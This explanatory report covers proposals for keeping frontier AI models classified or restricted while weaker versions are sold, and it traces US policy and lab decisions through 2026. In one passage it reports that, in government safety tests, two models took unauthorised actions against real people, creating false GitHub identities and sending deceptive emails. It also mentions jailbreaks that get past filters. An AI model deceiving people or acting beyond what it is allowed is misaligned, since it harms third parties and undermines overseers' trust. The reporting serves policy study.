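# Keeping the strongest AI models classified while weaker versions are sold

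## How a two-tier arrangement would work

In a two-tier arrangement, a government keeps the most capable AI models secret and shares them only with organisations it approves, while companies continue to sell weaker or older models to everyone else. No government is known to run one in full. The United States came nearest in June 2026, when an executive order set up a voluntary process for giving federal agencies early access to the strongest models. People who propose such arrangements worry mostly about hacking, because a model that can find security flaws in a bank's software for the bank can also find them for a thief.

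### Models, weights and servers

These models are general-purpose systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. They take in text and images and produce text, computer code or a series of actions on a computer. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability any developer has reached, so models lose the label as the technology improves. OpenAI's o3 was a frontier model in the spring of 2025 but is not one now.

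A developer makes a model by running a huge computation over text and other data. The computation adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output is good enough. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives the count as 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The weights are stored in ordinary files, and anyone with those files and enough computers can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

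Most users never get a model's weights. They send requests to the company's servers through a website or their own software, and receive only the answers. The company can log a request, refuse it, or cut the customer off. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two models for all its customers at short notice after a government directive.

The developer of an open-weight model posts the files for anyone to download. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes a market in which any firm with servers can host these files and competition pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. A government that lets the public rent a model can withdraw access later, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

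### What classification does

Classification is a formal government decision to make something secret, so that only cleared people may see it and the state can punish disclosure. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) lists the American levels as Confidential, Secret and Top Secret.

Classifying a model mostly determines where its files may be kept. Classified files belong on approved networks, some of which have no internet connection. *The classified frontier* (2026), a commentary that circulates as a blog repost and should be read with some caution, describes how this worked for OpenAI's o3. It reports that in May 2025 an OpenAI representative brought the model's weights to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked briefcases, with armed guards, because the laboratory's supercomputer is on one of these offline networks. OpenAI was selling o3 to the public at the time, so the model itself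 was not classified, although the laboratory's copy was secret.

People who work with classified material need a clearance and a reason to see the particular item, and they risk prosecution if they pass it on. That risk does not always prevent leaks. In early 2023, Top Secret assessments of the war in Ukraine appeared in Discord chat rooms, and Jack Teixeira, whom the FBI arrested for the leak, later pleaded guilty. The clearance rules would affect an AI company immediately. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group friendly to the Trump administration, estimates in *Under the Radar* (2026) that more than half of the researchers at the top AI companies are foreign nationals. A company whose best model became classified would presumably have to stop many of them from working on it.

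Nuclear weapons have a stricter regime. American law treats information about their design as secret from the moment it exists, or "born secret". Mark and Scher point out that this covers private and academic work as well as the government's own. This matters for AI because private companies build the frontier models. A government could classify a model after a company finishes it, but by then hundreds of people without security clearances may have used it. Or it could follow the nuclear rule and treat any model above some level of capability as secret from the start.

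The government would also have to choose between classifying the weights and classifying the research. If it hides only the weights, rivals can read the published methods and build their own models. If it hides the methods, the secrecy rules must cover universities and every competing firm. Mark and Scher treat controlling a model's release and keeping the research behind it secret as separate tools. They concede that secrecy would be harder to maintain for AI than for nuclear technology, because AI needs no rare material like enriched uranium.

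### Two tiers, a lag and a gap

The top tier consists of models a government reserves for itself and users it approves. The public tier consists of models anyone may buy or download. Two quantities describe the gap between the tiers, and people often confuse them.

The lag is the time a capability takes to get from the top tier to the public tier. The gap is the difference in capability between the tiers at one moment. If a top-tier model can first break into a certain kind of network in January and a public model can first do it in July, the lag is six months. The gap in July is whatever else top-tier models have become able to do since January, which may be very little or a great deal.

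Public models already lag behind internal ones without government involvement, because companies use a new model internally while their engineers tune it for customers. The America First Policy Institute puts the internal models of early 2026 about two months ahead of the public ones, but it does not explain how it arrived at that figure. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later.

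Gaps are harder to state because they depend on the test. In July 2026 the British and American government testing institutes compared Kimi K3 with the leading closed American models, whose weights the companies do not release. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results. On a simulated company network with 32 steps to full control, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten tries, against six or seven for the strongest closed models. On 41 tasks that involved attacking a web browser's code, the best closed models reached the most severe outcome about twenty times and Kimi K3 never did. Depending on the measure, Kimi K3's result was therefore about 60 per cent of the closed models' result, about a sixth of it, or zero. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so they measured what those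 models could do, not what a paying customer could get out of them.

That comparison involves a third quantity, catch-up time, which is how long outsiders need to match a capability the leader already has. A government can set the lag for its own companies but has much less control over catch-up time.

### Four ways to weaken the public version

The simplest design is to withhold the newest model and sell an older one. Companies may well do this on their own. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, asked researchers what laboratories would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected the laboratories to keep such models inside and a fifth expected a public release. One researcher described a company that trains a large model, never sells it, and uses its answers to train cheaper models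 for customers. Training one model on the answers of a stronger one is called distillation.

Withholding the strongest model hides the most, because outsiders cannot test or distil it and may not know it exists. Rivals can still distil the older model, and according to the Manhattan Institute, fear of this helps explain why the leading American laboratories do not release even their old weights. The secret model could also be stolen, and everyone outside the top tier would then face an attacker using a model they have never been able to study.

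A company can instead sell the same model with some uses blocked, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) describes the company's Fable 5 as a limited version of Mythos 5, which only a small group could use. Customers keep nearly all the value for ordinary work. The filter blocks certain uses, in this case chiefly hacking and biology, but the model still has the underlying ability. A user who words requests in a way that gets past the filter, known as a jailbreak, has something close to the top-tier model. The US Commerce Department reportedly acted on that fear three days after Fable's launch.

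Filters hold up worse on open weights, since users can modify the model on their own machines. Chinese developers have started to weaken their models before releasing them. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot cut the offensive hacking abilities of recent models before release, and that Alibaba did not release the weights of its newest Qwen model.

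A fixed delay withholds a model for a set period so that defenders can repair their systems before attackers get the same tool. The June order works partly this way, with up to 30 days of government access before a developer releases a model to other trusted partners (organisations approved to use it before the public may). BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, records that a draft in May allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. Louise Marie Hurel, in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary for a London defence think tank, asks whether 30 days is the least a security review needs or just the figure both sides could accept. BGR's account suggests the latter. Any fixed delay may end before the repairs are finished.

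Finally, a company or government can restrict the full version to a list of approved customers. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google did this with Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September 2026, when only vetted cybersecurity experts could use it at first, with early access for the US government. Outsiders know such a model exists, and usually how well it scores, but they can't use it. If the approved customers reach it through the company's servers, the weights stay private as well. Adding customers increases the number of employees and passwords through which access can leak, but a short list may exclude a hospital or foreign ally that needs the tool to defend itself.

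In practice, developers combine these designs. Google intends to release Argon widely after testing, so its access list also delays the wider release. Mythos and Fable combined an access list for the full model with a filter for everyone else.

### Classified, export-controlled or unreleased

News reports tend to run together three situations in which the public cannot get a model.

| | Who decides | Who loses access | Who may talk about it |
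| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classified model | A government | Everyone without clearance, citizens included | Cleared people, among themselves |
| Model under export control | A government | Foreigners without a licence | Anyone, apart from sharing the controlled technology |
| Model its developer withholds | The company | Whomever the company leaves out | Anyone not bound by a contract |

Export controls are aimed at foreigners. The Commerce Department's directive of June 2026 would have allowed Americans to keep using Fable 5, but it also covered foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell them apart from its other customers, so it shut the model off for everyone. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* puts the length of the shutdown at nineteen days. During that time, the export control had about the same effect on the public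 as classification would have, though nothing about the model had become secret.

A developer's own decision is the weakest of the three because the developer can reverse it at any time, as Google can with its restriction on Argon.

The June 2026 order adds another source of confusion. It provides for a classified test to decide which models qualify for government review as "covered frontier models", but the models themselves are not classified.

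### What the rule has to settle

The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, lets the director of the National Security Agency set the threshold for the top tier, based on a classified test of hacking ability. The White House finished the detailed framework in August but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders cannot see what the threshold is. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a critical analysis from the Center for American Progress, describes the covered models as those that match or exceed today's most advanced ones.

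A threshold defined relative to the strongest models rises as they improve, so some models will always be above it. If the threshold is instead a fixed capability, such as taking over a company network unaided, cheap models will eventually reach it, and the government must then either restrict most of the market or raise the threshold.

The America First Policy Institute objects that the order's testing covers only models a company plans to release, not those it uses internally. It wants companies to disclose a model as soon as it beats their previous best. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the framework also exempts open-weight models from American companies, which may be a larger gap. If the aim is to stop a capability from spreading, this exemption is strange, because an open-weight release is the only kind nobody can undo.

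Limiting the strongest model to a short list of users reduces the risk of leaks, but it also means fewer people can use the model for defence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a presidential memorandum issued three days after the order tells agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to national security staff, which favours a longer list. Someone also has to decide whether a trusted partner's foreign employees may use the model, whether the partner gets a filtered or unfiltered version, and how long its access lasts. Hurel's commentary for RUSI argues that the term "trusted partner" settles none of these questions, because it describes a political status and not a level of access.

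The restriction could end on a set date, at a capability threshold, or depending on what foreigners sell. A date is easy to plan around but takes no account of what the model can do. A threshold rule would lift the restriction once tests find the risk low enough. For open-weight models, the Manhattan Institute proposes combining a schedule with testing, so that releases are regular and predictable but each follows an independent risk evaluation.

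The foreign test, which export officials call foreign availability, lifts the restriction once buyers can get an equivalent abroad. The reasoning appears in a 2024 US government report, which observed that if other countries able to build such models do not restrict their weights, the risks remain whatever American policy is (NTIA, chapter "Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models"). But under this rule the timing depends on foreign companies, and foreign governments can change it. Ding and Anderson describe a draft Chinese proposal that could limit the overseas deployment of "world-leading" models. If Beijing adopted it, Washington could keep its own restrictions for longer.

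The United States has kept the better version of a technology for itself before, with satellite imagery, GPS and cryptography, and faced the same questions each time. With AI, it can write any lag into a rule, but the actual gap also depends on how fast the top tier improves and how quickly outsiders catch up, and no rule for American companies can set either. It is therefore unclear whether a government can choose a gap and then keep it.

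## What the United States government and the laboratories did in 2026

The first restriction of 2026 came from a company, Anthropic, which announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but did not put it on general sale. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool. SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, reported in June that the model could also put together the steps of a working attack, which saves hackers considerable time. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities by then.

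Glasswing limited access to those on a list, and it also delayed wider release. On 9 June Anthropic moved to two products, Mythos 5 for a small group and Fable 5, the filtered version, for everyone else.

The whole delay was longer than those dates suggest. According to *Same Song, New Ticker* in Tech Trenches, a personal newsletter hostile to Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X in October that it had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Both the dates and the estimate of the lost lead are his own, and a chief executive has reasons to describe a delay as a sacrifice. But if he is roughly right, the four-month delay used up much of the time when only Anthropic had the capability. A much longer delay would have protected fewer people, because a rival would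 have had something similar to sell.

### The order of 2 June and the memorandum of 5 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It gave the agencies until 1 August to build the classified test of hacking ability and design a voluntary framework around it. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still under development would count as a covered frontier model, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the trusted partners who get the model next. A final clause rules out using any of this to require a licence or permit to develop or release a model.

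The period of up to 30 days is counted back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release, and it has no minimum. Under the text, a developer could give the government two days before the partners get the model and the partners a year before the public does, or give the government 30 days and the partners one day. The order therefore requires release to the government first, then to partners, then to everyone else, but doesn't fix the time between the first release and the last.

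The list of partners could also become very long. Another part of the order tells the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". There are many thousands of these organisations. Giving them access makes sense for defence, since a small hospital is an easy target, but a model that thousands of organisations can use is not very secret.

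Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argued that Trump could not have made the scheme compulsory by this order. A mandatory licence needs either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new act of Congress, and the journal expected courts to block anything else at once. That seems right about licensing, but it mattered less than it might have because the administration could cut off a model under another law, and did so ten days later.

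Three days after the order, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. It aims to get AI into use faster and to protect the models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) in GovExec, a trade publication for federal officials.

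Trump gave the agencies 120 days to change their buying rules so that they could adopt the most advanced models quickly, "closing the capability gap" between what the public has and what national security staff have. In context, this must mean that the public was ahead, which counts against the idea that the United States already has a secret top tier of models. An ordinary subscriber could use a new model on the day of its release, while an intelligence analyst waited for a contract and a security approval.

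The memorandum also tells agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system the armed forces depend on. A company that runs a model on its own servers can do all three, so this pushes agencies towards contracts that forbid such interference or towards copies they run themselves. Trump also asked for a plan for high-security computing centres, and for partnerships to help willing companies protect their models from theft and distillation, which may include vetting their staff. A classified annex was due within 90 days. Agencies are to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, so a company with large government contracts has a reason to cooperate even where it doesn't have to.

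Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* for the Arms Control Association, interprets the two directives together as a shift to a more cautious, "custodial" stance. That description fits the order better than the memorandum, which is mostly about buying and using models faster.

### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In response, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. On 16 June the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute in New York, called the ban "chaotic". The government restored access for more than 100 American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

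Nobody seems to have planned it, but Fable 5 passed through three of the four designs in three weeks. It was first sold as a filtered version of a stronger model. Then nobody could use it, and customers went back to older models, as they would if a government withheld the newest one. Then only about a hundred approved organisations could use it. The sequence also harmed defenders, since a hospital using Fable to check its own software lost access on the same day as everyone else.

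PYMNTS, a payments news site, notes that the controls came before the agencies had put the June order into effect. The classified test was not due until August, so officials presumably judged Fable without it. The site also quotes Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, as saying that the government overreacted to predictable problems because it had done "no preparatory work". He called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

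*What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, drew the stronger conclusion that the voluntary programme was in fact an involuntary system of approval before release. Its author had predicted this at the signing, and by 26 June he regarded the loss of Fable as proof. The episode shows that the government could take a model off the market at short notice. It is weaker evidence about the order, because the Commerce Department acted under export law and would have had the same power without it.

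### GPT-5.6 Sol and its approved customers

The next frontier model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. PYMNTS reports that the administration "pressured" OpenAI to restrict it to a small group of partners that the administration approved. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026), a CNN report, describes this as a request. OpenAI started with about 20 partners, each approved individually, and released the model to the public on 9 July.

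The lag was about two weeks, counting from 26 June, when the Foundation for American Innovation's commentary was already describing the restriction. This was the clearest example in 2026 of an access list that a government requested. Every step was informal. No published order covered GPT-5.6, and the request did not rely on any of the powers that the Commerce Department had used against Anthropic. But OpenAI received the request while its main competitor could not sell its best product, and a company in that position would probably not treat a request as optional. It is not known whether officials made any threats.

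Two weeks is short compared with the four months for Mythos. A large bank could scan its most important systems in that time, but probably could not repair everything it found. Only 20 partners had early access, so the great majority of organisations that would have to defend themselves against users of GPT-5.6 got it on the same day as those users.

### Gold Eagle

On 14 July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to address the repair problem. The June order had asked for it within 30 days. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it with AI firms, banks, utilities and makers of open-source software. Unlike the model framework, it was announced publicly, although officials declined to name the companies involved.

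Gold describes the problem officials had in mind. Once many organisations have models that find flaws, they scan the same software and report the same flaws, and some of the reports are wrong. Gold Eagle is supposed to stop the duplication, check that each flaw is real, and have engineers from government and industry decide which to fix first. MeriTalk's *New ‘Gold Eagle’ Platform to Fight Cyber Vulnerabilities, White House Says* adds that Gold Eagle was already taking in reports when the White House announced it.

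It does not restrict any model, so it isn't a tier. It makes the delays useful, because a head start helps defenders only if they repair things during it. The hardest cases are in open-source software, which is used nearly everywhere and often maintained by unpaid volunteers. Gold recalls a 2021 bug in one such program that left hundreds of millions of devices open to attack. A bank can put a security team to work on a warning the same afternoon, but a volunteer with a day job may not get to it within 30 days, whichever model found the flaw.

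Participation is also voluntary. The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an analysis for companies, notes that Gold Eagle doesn't require companies to report anything or change the separate process for reviewing models. When Gold Eagle launched, the main legal protections for companies that share this kind of information, which come from a 2015 law, were due to expire on 30 September 2026. Without them, a company has to consider whether what it tells the government about a security flaw in its systems could later be used against it in a lawsuit.

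### The unpublished August framework

On Tuesday 4 August, three days after the deadline, officials briefed the leading companies on the finished framework at the White House. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026, in Fortune) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present and reports that the companies in the room agreed to the framework. The White House did not publish the document. Outsiders know about it from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters, mainly for Nolan's article and Axios' *Scoop*. The two accounts agree, but they are not fully independent because Nolan partly relies on Axios.

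| | In the published order | Reported from unnamed sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Those above a threshold in a classified test of hacking ability | Closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, neither term defined |
| Open models | Not mentioned | Excluded, with no restriction on them once released |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | A 30-day review before release |
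| Stage of the model | Developers may ask about models under development | As close to public release as possible |
| Handling | Protections for confidentiality, security and insider risk | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees |
| Who decides | The NSA director sets the threshold, after consulting others | Officials from several agencies carry out the review |
| Trusted partners | Developers and government choose them together | No known list, and no answer on whether foreign governments qualify |

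On paper this is a fixed delay followed by an access list. It is narrower than the order because its definition covers only closed-source models, so any company that publishes its weights falls outside the review, however capable its model is. Nolan found that some makers of open models saw this as an advantage, since a company trying to catch up would face fewer obstacles, while others feared that customers would prefer closed models because they would look "government-approved".

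Chinese open models are the obvious difficulty for the framework. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source familiar with the discussions said the framework works because American companies want to stay in the government's "good graces", and added, "China doesn't care about that." Another source described limits on the use of Chinese models as a separate, ongoing fight over access and government purchasing. The framework can therefore delay an American closed model by a month, but it has no effect on when a comparable Chinese model appears.

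Axios writes that employees "would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days, but does not say whose employees. They could be the government's, since officials would be handling a company's most valuable files. Nolan takes them to be the company's own, which would mean that a developer has to stop or reduce its own use of a model while officials examine it. If she is right, this is the only part of the American arrangement that affects how companies use models internally. The limits would still come late, because officials reportedly asked for models that are nearly ready to launch, and a company's researchers may have used them for weeks or months by then.

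The NSA reportedly wants access to "all" models. That would remove the need to decide which models to include, but it would go well beyond the order, which applies to covered models and relies on voluntary submission.

A government that wants the unfiltered version of every new model needs high-security storage, because testing a strong model can itself do damage. Nolan reports that in tests in July by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The models created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain real software. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, as a tester must to find out what a model can do. It traced the 19 actions to a few connected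 behaviours, so the count overstates how many separate things went wrong.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stricter AI rules, criticized the secrecy and compared the framework to a safety rulebook that only the companies are allowed to read. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes such rules, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bill on frontier AI, wanted a civilian agency to do the work in the open. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

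Because the threshold is secret, outsiders don't know which models it covers and can't work out how long the government and its partners had a model before the public did. A customer can't tell whether a month's delay was for review or for marketing.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic withheld themselves

On 1 September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, the highest level on its own scale and one no earlier OpenAI model had reached. It began the rollout two days later but limited the full hacking functions to a small group of testers. Anthropic took the same approach with Mythos and Fable.

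On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to the chronology in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said that it had to weigh the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Mythos had raised concern mostly about who would use it, whereas the concern here was what the model might do without being asked. An access list does little to reduce that danger, because careful, well-meaning customers face it as much as careless ones do. OpenAI used the simplest of the four designs, withholding the new model and continuing to offer GPT-6 Astra.

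At the end of September, Trump and six companies signed an accord on what the White House calls super intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, with commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. These commitments concern how companies supervise their models and don't settle who may use them.

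Much of the press reported Anthropic's announcement of 30 November as a six-week delay to a new model's release. Johnson (2026) did so in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, on the site CyberScoop, but the passages Johnson quotes are about other decisions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that catch misuse. It had also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

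Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Pre-training is the first and largest of the computations that produce a model's weights, so this model did not exist yet. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also treats this delay as a separate matter. Amodei said that no incident had caused it and that the company wanted time to protect its weights better and to work on alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

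Some of these measures widen the gap and others narrow it. Pausing general release widens it, because Anthropic's staff and any early users have a model that customers can't buy. Postponing pre-training slows the top tier but not the public tier, which gives everyone else time to catch up. Limiting internal use also narrows the gap in practice, because a company gains less from a model that its own researchers can't fully use, as does Anthropic's new rule that it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones. None of the four designs covers these last measures, because they assume that somebody in the top tier is using the strongest model.

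Tech Trenches argues that outsiders can check almost none of this, since only Anthropic saw the original schedule and only Anthropic decides when the work is good enough. The same newsletter supplies the best evidence that the postponement was real. In its 26 October filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic had already told investors that it had put off pre-training for more than a month to protect its weights against theft, and a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. The newsletter also notes that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to customers on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so the pause on general release can't have covered every model.

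Amodei wants these steps to become mandatory. According to Mathur, he proposes a law that would let regulators block a model's training or internal use, as well as its commercial release, if they found the risk unacceptable. The June order gives regulators no comparable power, since its review begins only when a company decides to submit a model.

On 3 December officials met the accord's six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) to agree on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them from the White House's statement. By 31 December each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models, and to announce how it will make sure that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for internal controls,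 and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. Auditors might learn a good deal about unreleased models this way, but the statement, as CNA reports it, does not require companies to tell the public about such models or to hand them over.

### Models on classified networks

The government classified a test in 2026, and probably a threshold, but there is no public sign that it has classified a frontier model. In each restriction described above, the public knew the model's name and the company was free to discuss it, which would not be true of a classified model. This shows only that none of the known cases involved a classified model, since a successful secret would leave no public sign.

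Commercial models run on classified networks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum records that in May the Department of War, as the administration calls the Pentagon, announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their models on its classified systems. The o3 weights at Los Alamos are an earlier example. In these cases the network and whatever officials type into the model are secret, but the model is one that the public can buy, or a close relative of it.

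Some of these relatives are government-only versions. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. It said that they refuse less often when working with classified information and better understand intelligence and defence documents. An intelligence analyst needs a model that will read a report on a nerve agent, which a public model's filter may well block. The government's version differs from the public's mostly in its permissions and specialist training, and these differences are weak evidence that it is more capable in general.

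This arrangement could still produce a classified model. The June memorandum lets agencies customise commercial models, or build their own where a commercial product won't do, and directs the defence and intelligence agencies to start exchanging models and data across their secure networks. If an agency trains a copy of a commercial model further on secret documents, the new weights would presumably be classified too, because a model can sometimes reproduce text it was trained on. Anyone could rent the original model, and the classified version's advantage over it would come from the documents.

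## The case for a classified top tier

Almost nobody has argued in print for the whole two-tier arrangement, so this section combines arguments from people who want parts of it, often for different reasons.

### Who makes the case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a hedge fund, comes closest to making this case. Fortune (2025) compares the purpose of his 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*, to that of the "Long Telegram", in which the diplomat George Kennan warned Washington about the Soviet Union. One chapter, *IV. The Project*, predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the American government will have a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. It also predicts that the leading companies will merge into the project more or less voluntarily and that a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site.

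In Aschenbrenner's account, the government would keep the military uses, and companies would develop civilian ones once the most dangerous period had passed. He addresses what the public would get in the meantime only in a footnote, where he expects open-weight models to continue "a couple years behind". He says his main claim is a forecast, not a recommendation, but he also calls a government project the only sane option.

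Mark and Scher consider classifying AI research the way the government classifies nuclear research. They call this sound policy but say their paper does not endorse making it a priority. No agency has the power to do it, so Congress would have to pass a law. Courts would probably treat that law as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, and the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher think the constitutional protection of speech probably does not cover model weights, so the government could classify those with less legal trouble than the methods behind them.

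The America First Policy Institute wants officials to see companies' unreleased models and approves of giving defenders and the government priority, but it does not ask for the models to be withheld from the public. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a policy report, calls for much more government involvement in protecting the research. It cites a formal recommendation for an AI "Manhattan Project" from a commission that advises Congress on China. An essay in War on the Rocks (2025), a defence publication, criticises laboratories working on potentially superintelligent systems for still operating like ordinary technology companies.

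Officials defended the June export controls as a way to keep the models from foreigners. In its letter, as quoted by RUSI, the Commerce Department referred to technologies "essential to the national security of the United States". According to the America First Policy Institute, officials feared that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would use the models. Neither reason requires keeping a model from Americans.

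### A military and intelligence lead

1. A strong enough model gives the state that has it a large advantage over a state that doesn't.
2. The advantage lasts only until the rival has an equivalent.
3. Selling the model, or publishing how it works, helps the rival get there sooner.

So the state should keep the strongest models to itself for as long as it can.

Aschenbrenner makes the largest claim for the advantage. He expects superintelligence to make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. Nobody has built such a system, and the evidence from 2026 mostly concerns hacking, which is useful to an intelligence agency but falls far short of making an arsenal obsolete.

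Aschenbrenner's best example of successful secrecy comes from the Second World War. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor, and his colleague Leo Szilard talked him out of publishing. A German physicist then measured graphite wrongly, with no published result to check against, and the German programme turned to heavy water, which it never obtained in sufficient quantity. Aschenbrenner thinks this doomed the German bomb. A history that Mark and Scher quote says only that the German effort might have gone quite differently had Fermi published. Fermi withheld a research result, though, so the episode is better evidence for hiding methods than for keeping a finished model off the market.

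The government has also had a more practical reason to want a short list of users, which is limited computing power. In the spring of 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to 70 more organisations. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, it cited national security but also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve them and the government at once. The objection did not last, and on 2 June Anthropic announced that about 150 organisations would join Project Glasswing, after several weeks of work with the government and others (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

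Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, made the general case in October, saying that the country must "stay on the cutting edge" because China, Russia, Iran and North Korea all have significant technical ability (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage*). That goal is compatible with selling the strongest models, provided the armed forces get them as early as anyone else. Secrecy helps the country keep its lead only if customers' access to the models speeds up rivals.

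### Copying and theft

1. Outsiders can distil a model only if they can get answers from it.
2. To steal it, they have to reach its weights, or the people and documents that explain how to build it.
3. A classified model answers only cleared users, and fewer people and machines have contact with it.

So rivals will find it harder to copy.

Distillation is already happening on a large scale. According to *The classified frontier*, Anthropic caught three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, generating more than 16 million conversations with its Claude models as training data. Companies can block suspicious accounts, but the copiers open new ones. A model with no public accounts avoids this problem, but it is unclear how much withholding it would slow the copiers.

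Aschenbrenner makes the theft argument in *Lock down the labs*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*. A thief who takes a model's weights gets the benefit of all the money and research that went into them. Aschenbrenner reports an unnamed security expert's estimate that China, if it made the theft its top priority, could probably take the weights even after a private company's crash security programme. The expert thought only something like a government project would bring the chance down to single digits.

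The protections he has in mind include data centres with no outside connection, guarded like military bases, and a rule that more than one person must approve any code before it runs. They would cover the computers that answer users' requests as well as those that train the model. This comes close to ruling out sales, since it's hard to see how millions of customers could send requests to a data centre with no outside connection.

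Aschenbrenner thinks the effort is worth it because of the size of the lead it could protect. A country one or two years ahead could stop for six months to do safety research, which a lead of one or two months would not allow.

Two cases show that a thief may need only simple tools. A Google engineer pasted code into Apple's Notes program, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. In October 2026 prosecutors announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a software engineer at OpenAI, whom they accuse of hiding a recording device in an office used for confidential meetings. Frudd reports that Clayton presented the case, which remains an allegation, as proof of how far people will go to keep up with the United States.

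Neither case involved the theft of a finished model's weights. RAND, a research institute, says techniques are harder to guard than weights, because weights can sit in one protected place while techniques are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Aschenbrenner thinks the techniques can be protected because only a few dozen people need the details of any one breakthrough. If *America's Superintelligence Project* is right that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading laboratory, classification could protect only methods developed later.

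### Time for defenders

1. A model that finds security flaws for attackers can find the same flaws for defenders.
2. Defenders who get it first can make repairs before attackers have it.
3. Attackers will get something equivalent eventually.

So the developer or the government should hold the model back for a while and give it to defenders.

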